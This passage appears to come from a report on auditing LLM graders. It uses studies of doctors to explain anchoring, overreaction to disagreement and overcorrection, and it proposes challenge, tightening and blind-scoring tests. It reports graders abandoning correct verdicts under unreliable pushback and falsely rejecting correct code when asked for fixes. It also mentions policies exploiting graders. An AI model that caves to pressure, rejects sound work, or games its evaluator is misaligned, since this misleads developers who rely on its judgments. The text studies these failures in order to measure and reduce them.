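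They compared the model's confidence in its first answer with the ideal value from Bayes' rule. If the model's initial confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, its confidence should become

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a model is 90% confident in its answer, disagreement from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should reduce that confidence to 79%, so the model should still keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

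| Average confidence minus the ideal value | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Supporting advice | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Opposing advice | +0.09 | −0.30 |

With no advice, the model was well calibrated when it couldn't see its first answer. Seeing that answer made it overconfident even though it had no new information, and it never changed its answer in that condition. The second error was overreacting to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice reduced the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

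When an adviser disagreed with an answer that the model could see, the two errors partly cancelled out. Average confidence was only 0.09 too high, so an auditor who tested only this condition might conclude that the model was nearly unbiased. But changing the prompt can remove one error and leave the other. Hiding the first answer raised the rate of switching after opposing advice from 39.2% to 85.0%, so hiding old verdicts to reduce anchoring may make a grader more likely to change its verdict when challenged.

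Some of the switching was unjustified. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question does no better than chance, so its advice should have no effect. When the model couldn't see its own initial answer, it still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy.

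Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying the answer it saw. On an easy task, identifying the even number in a pair, they replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so its final answer still depended on the question. In another experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model more likely to keep it: it changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors consistency with its own earlier answers.

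Seeing its own earlier verdict can't explain every kind of anchoring in a model. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became more likely to give a wrong label after seeing that label from a different classifier. The explanation also fits Dutta and Moharir's judges only loosely. They were almost as stable when given the original prompt again as when asked to reconsider, so their stability need not have come from seeing their own verdicts.

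GPT-4o showed both errors too. The reasoning model o1-preview also kept its answer more often when that answer was visible, but the researchers had no access to its probabilities, so they couldn't test its response to disagreement in the same way. A small DeepSeek model did not follow advice, so the researchers could not analyse it further. Kumaran and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, with the two errors as its main result.

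### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have tested the leading graders of late 2026 with the full set of repeat, neutral and challenge follow-ups, though more recent work covers parts of the problem.

The first error has a close parallel in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

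*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) studied 59 model versions and found less sign of this loyalty when the answer was wrong. In one matched test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer that the researchers had retained, whichever of two authors the label named. This is encouraging, but a test of wrong answers can't show whether the same models would also abandon right ones.

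Bad advice could still mislead some of the models. In navigation tasks on two grids, they reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. That gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. On another 96 maps, Satla and Nagaraj added a condition with no advice, which isolates the harm. Bad advice cut Command A's success rate by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54, even though both models could see the whole map. These results are a reason to test a grader, but navigation is too different from grading to use them to estimate how it will perform.

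### The three-arm challenge test

The test compares a challenge with two kinds of follow-up that contain no objection.

1. Collect outputs whose correct verdicts are known, from experts or from planted defects. Include both outputs that the grader judges correctly at first and outputs that it gets wrong.
2. Record the grader's first verdict on each output and save the conversation.
3. Run three separate follow-ups. The **repeat** arm sends the original prompt in a fresh call. The **neutral** arm continues the saved conversation and asks for the verdict again. The **challenge** arm continues it with an objection that names a verdict, pass or fail, chosen by coin toss.
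4. Count corrections and backfires in each arm, then compare how often the final verdict matches the named one in the challenge and neutral arms.

The repeat arm measures ordinary noise, and the neutral arm measures the effect of being asked again. Each follow-up should start from the same saved conversation. When Dutta and Moharir challenged their judges three times in a row, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the first challenge, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third, so checking only the last verdict would have missed many of the changes.

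The challenge has to make sense whether or not it agrees with the grader's verdict. "You're wrong, this should pass" is confusing if the grader has just passed the output, whereas "Another reviewer gave this a pass" works either way. A grader may reasonably give another reviewer's opinion some weight, so the auditor can add that this reviewer is right only half the time. On a pass-or-fail question, the challenge should then ideally have no effect on the grader's verdict.

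Suppose a grader judges 400 outputs and gets 320 right. Its final verdicts in the challenge arm might be as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict right | 272 | 48 (backfires) |
| First verdict wrong | 24 (corrections) | 56 |

The grader changed 72 of its 400 verdicts, overturning 15% of its right ones and correcting 30% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. If 60 of the changes were towards the named verdict and 12 were away from it, matches with the named verdict rose by 48, or 12 percentage points. With no changes in the neutral arm, the steering effect is also 12 points. An equal number of changes in each direction would mean that the challenge made the grader change its verdicts without steering it towards the named one.

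A grader that ignored every objection would score perfectly on random challenges, so the auditor should also include sound objections, each pointing to a planted defect that the grader missed. The grader should accept these, and a low acceptance rate would show that it resists good objections as well as bad ones.

The correction rate is usually harder to measure, because a good grader makes few mistakes. In the example, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the backfire rate and 10 for the correction rate. The auditor can include extra outputs that the grader got wrong, but must then use the grader's normal accuracy in the break-even formula, not its accuracy on the test set. The auditor can also insert a wrong verdict into the conversation as if the grader had given it, as Kumaran and colleagues did with answers. Such mistakes are probably easier to correct than real ones,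 since the grader would not have made them.

A grader with more than two labels can also move from one wrong label to another, and these moves need their own count. Some replies will withdraw a verdict without giving a new one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of how models respond to pushback, excludes withdrawn and unclear answers from its counts in both directions. An auditor should report them separately, because a grader that withdraws a correct verdict has still given it up.

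The same study describes a software error that could ruin any of these counts. In the first run, a small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly, although the researchers had read conversations in which it was wrong. Their program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT". The researchers had saved the conversations, so after fixing the program they only had to repeat the classification, which took minutes and about 1,000 calls per model.

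## Testing whether the grader rejects correct work after an error or a demand for faults

A grader can become too severe even when nobody disputes its verdicts. A developer who finds that it passed bad work may tighten its instructions, or someone may prompt it to find and fix faults. These changes can help it catch more faulty outputs, but if it also starts rejecting correct ones, it has overcorrected. Medical researchers have studied how doctors react to bad outcomes by following what they do with their next patients.

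### Doctors after a striking case

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder) but can cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used Ontario health records to find doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin. For each doctor, they compared one patient treated before the bleed with another treated after it. They did the same for doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. The table shows the odds of prescribing warfarin after the event divided by the odds before it, with 95% confidence intervals.

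| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.00) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.19) |
| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.79) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.81) | 1.22 (0.96 to 1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97) | 1.23 (0.96 to 1.58) |

An odds ratio of 0.60 means the share of patients given warfarin fell from 48% to about 36%. Prescriptions for ACE inhibitors, heart drugs unrelated to the bleed, did not change significantly, so the doctors had not simply become less willing to prescribe drugs in general.

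A single bleed is weak evidence about the risks of warfarin. Suppose a doctor's estimate of the bleeding risk rests on the equivalent of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom bled. One more bleed raises the estimate from 3.0% to 3.1%, which hardly justifies withholding the drug from other patients. About 92% of the patients in the comparison were at high risk of stroke according to the guidelines, so most had a strong reason to take it. A doctor might have learned something specific from the bleed, such as a need to monitor patients more closely, but that would not be a reason to stop prescribing warfarin.

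Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from one they withheld. But the contrast with strokes is less certain than the fall in prescribing after bleeds, because the intervals in the last column include a sizeable rise.

Testing for blood clots in the lungs is a less clear case. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to Veterans Affairs emergency departments. Doctors tested 9.0% of these patients for a clot. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed one, that doctor's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). The rate did not rise after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, and doctors did not order more unrelated tests after diagnosing a clot.

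Morgenstern (2022), in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, argues that the rise in testing must be bias because it disappeared after ten days, whereas learning would have lasted. But Ly could not rule out an equally large effect in later periods. Testing was 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after the diagnosis than over the 60 days before. A rise confined to the first ten days would have added only about 0.2 points to that average, although the two comparisons use different baselines. How long a change lasts is also a poor guide to whether it was sensible, since the fall in warfarin prescribing lasted for most of a year and was still hard to justify.

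Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were excessive or made up for earlier undertesting. A commenter on Morgenstern's article similarly argued that a reminder can raise a doctor's estimate of a risk, and that for some diseases the higher estimate will be correct. Morgenstern accepted that the study can't show which testing rate is better, but thinks doctors generally test too much for clots. Ly's later study with colleagues suggests an exception, because doctors in it tested too little when a triage note mentioned heart failure.

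The health economist Manasvini Singh found that after complications in one delivery, physicians were more likely to switch their next patient to the other delivery method, a reaction that is harder to defend. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, the study covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. After complications in a caesarean, the chance of a switch to a vaginal delivery rose by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. After complications in a vaginal delivery, the chance of a switch to a caesarean rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

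Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that two patients who happen to see the same physician in succession usually don't closely resemble each other. If they did, switching could be sensible. Only the most recent delivery had an effect, and it disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. Switches after a complication were also followed by slightly worse outcomes, including more deaths of mothers or babies.

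In an article for The Conversation, *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh contrasts switching delivery methods after a complication with testing more after a missed diagnosis. An extra test always improves the chance of finding a disease, but changing the delivery method isn't certain to help. Writing for Tradeoffs, the physician Bapu Jena notes that both hospitals in the study were in one state and that the records did not include the original birth plans, so the complication may not have caused the switch.

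### When a stricter grader is justified

A grader that judges each output in a fresh call has no record of earlier errors. But the developer remembers a bad case and rewrites the prompt or rubric in response, so one error can affect thousands of later verdicts. Developers probably tighten graders more often than they loosen them, because a faulty output that passes may lead to a complaint, while the rejection of a correct output often goes unnoticed.

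Some extra severity is reasonable if a policy has learned to exploit the grader. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are normally faulty, and the grader puts the chance that a particular output is faulty at 20%. If the policy then picks up a trick that raises the faulty share to 30%, the odds of a fault rise by a factor of

(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) = 3.9

and the same evidence now implies a 49% chance. This adjustment should apply only to outputs that could contain the trick. A grader that becomes equally suspicious of everything makes the same mistake as a doctor who treats a new patient as though they were the last one.

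### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can make a grader stricter even when no error came before. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for a brief explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

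The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs rejected and the second is the share of buggy programs accepted.

| Grader | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
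| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

The fullest prompt increased false rejections in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with asking only for a verdict. Adding only a request for an explanation had no consistent effect, increasing false rejections in eight combinations and reducing them in six, including all three with Mistral.

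Asking a grader for more than a verdict can cause far more errors than it prevents. On MBPP, the largest of the benchmarks, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 451 when also asked for an explanation and a fix. It had accepted only 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict, so the added requests prevented at most 19 false acceptances and caused 267 more false rejections.

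The smaller differences are less reliable. When Jin and Chen ran the fullest prompt again in a later experiment, Claude's false-rejection rate on HumanEval was 46.0% instead of 36.0%. This 10-point gap is about as large as the rise they attribute to the prompt. GPT-4o's rise of 47 points is much too large to explain by variation between runs.

Asking for a fix makes a grader stricter, perhaps because the request suggests that the code probably has something wrong with it. In the fullest prompt, the grader gives its verdict before the fix, but it has already read the request by then. The grader may also favor "no" because only that verdict leads to the rest of the task. Jin and Chen did not test these explanations separately, and they used only one wording for each type of prompt. A useful control would ask for equally detailed work after either verdict.

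GPT-4o's explanations also suggest that it sometimes rejected code before finding a reason. Its explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected the program even though the explanation supported accepting it. When Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections, 48% cited a supposed logic error, often without an example showing it. Another 14% added a requirement that the task did not contain, 13% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary value and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a grader to ignore style would probably solve little of the problem.

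Newer models vary widely in how much correct work they reject. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, a test in which 12 current models judged matched pairs of correct and buggy chip designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. A low rate of missed faults is therefore a poor guide to how much correct work a grader rejects.

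Some graders err mainly by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, such acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors. Those percentages depend partly on how many right and wrong answers the judges saw, so they can't be compared directly with the false-rejection rates above.

### Running the proposed fix

One advantage of asking a grader for a fix is that a developer can run it. When a grader rejects a program and supplies corrected code, Jin and Chen's filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.

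| Original program | Grader's fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Reject, because the fix repaired a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Judge again, up to twice, then keep the rejection if still unresolved |

When both versions fail, the extra tests may be wrong, so the filter reverts to the benchmark's tests and shows the grader which of those failed.

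Across the five models, the filter reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, a small set of programs with known defects. The false acceptance rate rose by about one percentage point on HumanEval and two on QuixBugs, where the tests are less thorough.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see in practice, because the filter could use tests that largely define whether a program is correct. A developer who has such tests can run them on the original program and may not need a grader. Jin and Chen did not report how well the filter works with only the extra tests.

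A developer can do one part of the method without an answer key, by running the original and the fix on many inputs and comparing their outputs. If the outputs always match, the comparison provides no evidence that the grader's objection matters. If they differ on some input, a person or a fresh grader can decide which output the requirement calls for.

### How well reviewers aim their rejections

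A false rejection does further damage if it leads the policy to replace a correct answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced every rejection to its outcome. The policy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same answers without knowing the solutions, and the policy had one chance to revise each answer that a reviewer rejected.

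| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as the policy | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, too weak to solve the problems | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

As a reviewer, the policy's own model caught the most errors, but 18 of its 59 rejections were wrong. gpt-oss-20b caught fewer errors, but only 1 of its 28 rejections was wrong. It produced the only significant gain over no review, although its final accuracy may differ from that of self-review only by chance. Llama never rejected a correct answer because it accepted almost everything, so a low false-rejection rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is good.

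In one case, the policy had correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through points of a triangle. The reviewer, which was the same model, objected that the 17 sets of three points might not give 17 different circles. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of a triangle, as a reason for a lower count. The policy accepted this objection, which sounded expert but was wrong, and changed its answer to 7.

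Self-review did little damage overall only because the policy usually ignored false rejections. It kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 and switched to a wrong answer after the other three. An auditor who looked only at final answers would have counted those three and missed the other 15. But in reinforcement learning, a false rejection lowers the policy's reward even if the policy keeps its correct answer.

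Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability, but the experiment can't separate capability from other differences between the models because it used only one model at each level and only one reviewer judged its own work. The provider's limits cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which may have lowered both its false-rejection rate and the number of errors it caught. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have rejected some solutions because earlier steps were cut off.

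### Scoring outputs before and after a tightening

None of the studies discussed here measured both error rates before and after a developer tightened a grader that a policy had exploited. The closest example is in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes how MagicSchool, an educational AI company, instead made its graders less strict because false alarms were overwhelming human reviewers. To check that the less strict graders still worked, the company also ran them on severe failures that they should always catch.

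False alarms become a serious problem when failures are rare. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

A test of a tightened grader needs both kinds of output:

1. Collect equal numbers of correct and faulty outputs. The faulty ones should include the exploit and ordinary faults. The correct ones should include some that superficially resemble the exploit. After a new rule against vague praise, for example, these could be short comments that do analyse a student's work.
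2. Leave out any example that the developer used to write the new rule.
3. Score every output twice with the old grader, in fresh calls, to measure ordinary noise.
4. Tighten the grader and score the same outputs again.
5. Report the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates before and after, and count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

Wrong labels distort both rates, so the auditor should check the labels first. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* scores the same model answers against a benchmark's released labels and then against audited ones. The comparison shows how much of an apparent bias comes from wrong labels.

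Overall accuracy can hide a large change, as these invented results show.

| | Old grader | Tightened grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs rejected | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Faulty outputs accepted | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All verdicts that were right | 85% | 85% |

Equal numbers of correct and faulty outputs let the auditor measure both error rates with similar precision, but the grader's normal work may contain far fewer faulty outputs. If 90% of outputs are correct, the old grader makes 110 errors per 1,000 outputs and the tightened one makes 230. Tightening prevents 15 false acceptances but adds 135 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than nine times as harmful as a false rejection. That may be true for a grader that checks drug doses, but it is unlikely for one that checks essay style.

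The auditor can use the same outputs to test whether asking for faults makes the grader stricter. The auditor keeps the rubric fixed and compares three prompts, which request a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict with a fix.

A grader that judges a series of outputs in one conversation needs a further test, because a report of an earlier mistake can stay in its context. This test is the closest equivalent to the studies of doctors. Before the grader judges an unrelated output, the auditor tells it that it wrongly passed an earlier output, wrongly rejected one, or judged one correctly. In Temkit's experiments, the earlier verdicts varied, but the grader was not told that any were wrong. Testing both kinds of mistake matters because Singh's physicians moved away from whichever delivery method had just gone badly, and a grader might likewise become too lenient after being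 told of a false rejection.

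## Hiding the earlier judgment or warning about it

A developer who finds that an earlier score distorts later ones can easily remove it from the prompt or tell the grader to ignore it. A trial with doctors tested both remedies on misleading details in patients' cases, and removing the details worked far better than warning about them.

### Diagnosing again without the misleading detail

In *Misleading one detail*, Arzy, Brezis and colleagues (2009) gave 51 senior hospital doctors 10 written cases each. Every case contained one detail that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, and the doctors got 90% of the cases wrong. When the researchers left the detail out, the error rate fell to 30%. Warning the doctors about potentially misleading information did not improve their accuracy.

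Asking doctors for a specific action did help. They named the detail that had led them to their diagnosis, then worked out an alternative diagnosis without it. This cut the error rate of 90% by nearly half, to a little above 45%. The exercise singles out a detail to distrust, which a general warning does not do. It still reduced errors less than removing the detail did, probably because the doctors had to find the right detail and had already read it.

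Every case in the trial contained a misleading detail, so the trial can't show how much harm the exercise does when the most striking detail is accurate. In ordinary practice that detail is often right, and a doctor who sets it aside may abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Training doctors to recognise bias

Longer training might succeed where a brief warning fails. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested a 90-minute seminar that taught final-year medical students to watch for two errors in their own reasoning and deliberately counter them. One error is to stop looking after finding one diagnosis when the patient has two. The other is to choose a familiar diagnosis over a correct but uncommon one. More than three weeks after the seminar, 145 trained students and 46 untrained ones took the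 same computer-based examination.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found the right one, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups named a second diagnosis at least as often when the patient had only one as when the patient had two. Their main difficulty was therefore telling the two kinds of case apart, and urging them to search harder would not have solved it. The study was not randomised, and it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

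*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial whose participants ranged from students to senior doctors. Half of them completed a checklist after each of ten cases, with prompts such as whether they were sure and whether they had considered the opposite. They got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 without the checklist. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.94 to 0.45, and even the top of that interval is below the improvement the researchers had hoped for. But about three quarters of the people who started did not give usable answers, which weakens the comparison. In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt that it improved their thinking, so a favourable impression of a remedy is poor evidence that it works.

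A workshop for family doctors in training had similarly limited effects. *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents* (Smith and Slack, 2015) found that participants became better at planning how to counter a bias but no better at recognising when they were at risk of one. Their diagnoses also agreed with their supervisors' no more often than before.

Two studies of training had more encouraging results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals made fewer errors in diagnosing childhood bipolar disorder after training in specific biases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues in which students taught about biases did better on five cases designed to trigger those biases.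 Training may work better when it closely matches the cases that follow.

A model grader should be easier to warn than a doctor, because the developer knows which line of the prompt is misleading and can point it out on every call.

### Warning a grader about a prior score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was a warning to judge by the rubric alone and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and other revision data. The other was a step-by-step instruction to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. They tested on a single text, the summary on which GPT-4.1's scores had followed the prior score. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 calls without history and 100 with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

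| Added instruction | Score without history | Score with record | Shift | Change per extra prior point | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.429 | +0.27 | – |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.633 | +0.51 | 17.7% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.457 | −0.01 | 6.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the shift clearly larger. The warning increased it only slightly, which could be due to chance. Yet the warning almost eliminated the effect of the number. Fitting a straight line to each set of scores shows how the warning could do this without reducing the shift.

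| Added instruction | Estimated shift after a prior score of 1.0 | Estimated shift after a prior score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Step by step | −1.38 | +0.09 |
| Warning | −0.45 | −0.47 |

With the warning, every prior score lowered the new one by nearly half a point, including a near-pass, which had almost no effect without the warning. The average shift barely changed. If most drafts that return to a gate have only narrowly failed, these estimates suggest that the warning would make anchoring worse for a text like this one.

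The warning may have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the number while the rest of the record still made it grade more strictly, as happened on the creative-writing text. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

An auditor has to run the new prompt both with and without history and compare the two, because the warning raised scores by 0.26 even when there was no history to disregard. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily misread the slope as showing that the warning worked perfectly, or the rise in scores with the record attached, from 3.82 to 4.04, as showing that it removed about half of the bias.

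This experiment says little about other graders or other texts, and the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction.

### Warnings about wrong labels

The warning did better on the marketing messages that GPT-4.1 checked for compliance. On the 219 messages that the earlier classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a random wrong label without the warning lowered its accuracy by 7.76 percentage points. With the warning, accuracy was 74.43% whether or not it saw the wrong label. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a moderate loss remains possible. On seven messages, GPT-4.1 still switched from the right verdict to the wrong label it saw, but corrections on other messages offset these errors.

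The warning did not remove the effect on the 222 messages the classifier got wrong. GPT-4.1 labelled 29.7% of them correctly without the classifier's label and 22.5% with it.

| Added instruction | Right verdicts out of 441, no label shown | Right verdicts, wrong label shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step by step | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

Overall, the warning prevented more than half of the loss. It may have worked better here than it does with scores because a verdict changes only when the pull towards another label is strong enough, while even a weak pull that remains after the warning can move a score by a tenth of a point.

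All of the labels in this test were wrong, so ignoring them could only help. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of a warning. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, a cue from an apparent authority, then added an instruction to guard against such cues. With the instruction, the share of right verdicts that the cue overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

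By the break-even formula, the guard instruction is worthwhile only for a judge that is right more than 58% of the time without the cue. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the cue lowers its accuracy by 8.4 points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. If a judge is right half the time, the cue raises its accuracy by 6 points without the instruction and by only 3.5 points with it. These figures probably overstate how well the instruction works, because its writers knew which kind of cue it had to counter.

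A warning can also change judgments when there is nothing misleading to correct for. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested a reminder to read critically on models making decisions after seeing other people's opinions. The reminder reduced the influence of negative opinions by about 37%. But it also changed the models' standard, as the higher scores from GPT-4.1 did. Even when the models had seen no opinions, the reminder made them more cautious, lowering the share of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34%.

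Another example from medicine suggests that telling a model to think independently may achieve little. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for clinicians and an AI system to work together on a diagnosis. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that researchers later examined 58 of the cases. When the AI gave its opinion second, it was told to reason independently, but its answer still included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Agreeing with a clinician is not in itself an error, but an opinion that mostly repeats the clinician's adds little information.

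### Scoring blind, then revealing the history

Doctors in the misleading-detail trial had to diagnose with the detail first and without it afterwards, because they could not forget what they had read. A developer can reverse the order by giving the grader the history only after it has scored the draft.

1. **Score blind.** In a fresh call, show the grader the task, the source material, the rubric and the current draft. Leave out the earlier scores and comments, the attempt number and any statement that the draft is a revision.
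2. **Save the score.** The software stores it where later steps can't change it.
3. **Reveal the history.** Show the grader the earlier comments and scores, and ask whether they point to anything in the current draft that it missed. It must quote the passage concerned.
4. **Record both scores,** along with the reason for any difference.

No published study appears to have tested this sequence on graders, so it remains a proposal. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, suggest something similar for judges of AI systems in which several models discuss a question. They had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing the discussion that led to them. On one set of factual questions, seeing the discussion led Mistral-7B to give higher ratings when it supported the right answer and lower ratings when it supported a wrong one. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two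 other models did the opposite. A developer therefore can't correct for visible context by adding a fixed amount to every score, and needs the blind score for comparison.

Suppose a grader gives a draft 4.2 before seeing the earlier score and comments and 3.7 after seeing them, with a pass mark of 4.0. The lower score is justified if the grader now cites a missing figure that was requested in an earlier comment and that the rubric requires. If the grader gives no new reason, the earlier score probably lowered the new one, and the 4.2 should stand.

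If an auditor reveals the history in the same conversation where the grader gave its blind score, that score may anchor the second one. A small difference between the two scores then doesn't prove that the history has little influence. To measure that influence, the auditor should use a separate call that includes the history from the start, as Guerra and colleagues did.

Revealing the history on every draft doubles the number of calls. Developers could reveal it only for drafts near the pass mark, plus a random sample of the rest to check whether the history shifts scores in general.

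A developer who discovers an anchor late can still remove it and score the saved outputs again. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that its judges' prompt included an expected score for each item, such as 4 to 5, taken from human results. The researchers concluded that this raised the scores and made their comparison with humans partly circular. They then removed the expected scores and had the same three judges rate the same responses again.

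The draft itself can also reveal its history, for example in a cover note saying that the policy has fixed the reviewer's three complaints. Software can remove a separate note. If such remarks run through the text, another model can rewrite it without them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of this, in which a model removes mentions of a person's race or gender from a question before answering it. The grader should get the cleaned text in a new call, because the original remains visible in the old conversation. The rewriting model might also fix or introduce faults, so deleting whole sentences is safer than rephrasing them.

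### Checking requested changes separately

A blind grader can't tell whether the policy did what it was asked. If an editor asked for the third section to be cut by half and the introduction left alone, the new draft alone doesn't show whether the policy did either. The grader also can't tell whether the revision dropped something useful from the previous version.

Hiding too much can do harm when a policy acts on the grader's comments. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a model revise its answers to prompts that set specific constraints. Its first answers met 84% of the constraints. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task, its revised answers met only 70%. The revisions met 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when it received an accurate list of the failed constraints. Feedback from a judge that saw the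 user's request but not the constraints lowered the result nearly as much as feedback from one that saw neither.

Kumar and colleagues did not test hiding earlier scores, but their results are a reason to hide only the earlier judgments from the grader and still show it the requirements. Two separate calls can do this.

| | Change check | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Previous draft, new draft, list of requested changes | Task, source material, rubric, new draft |
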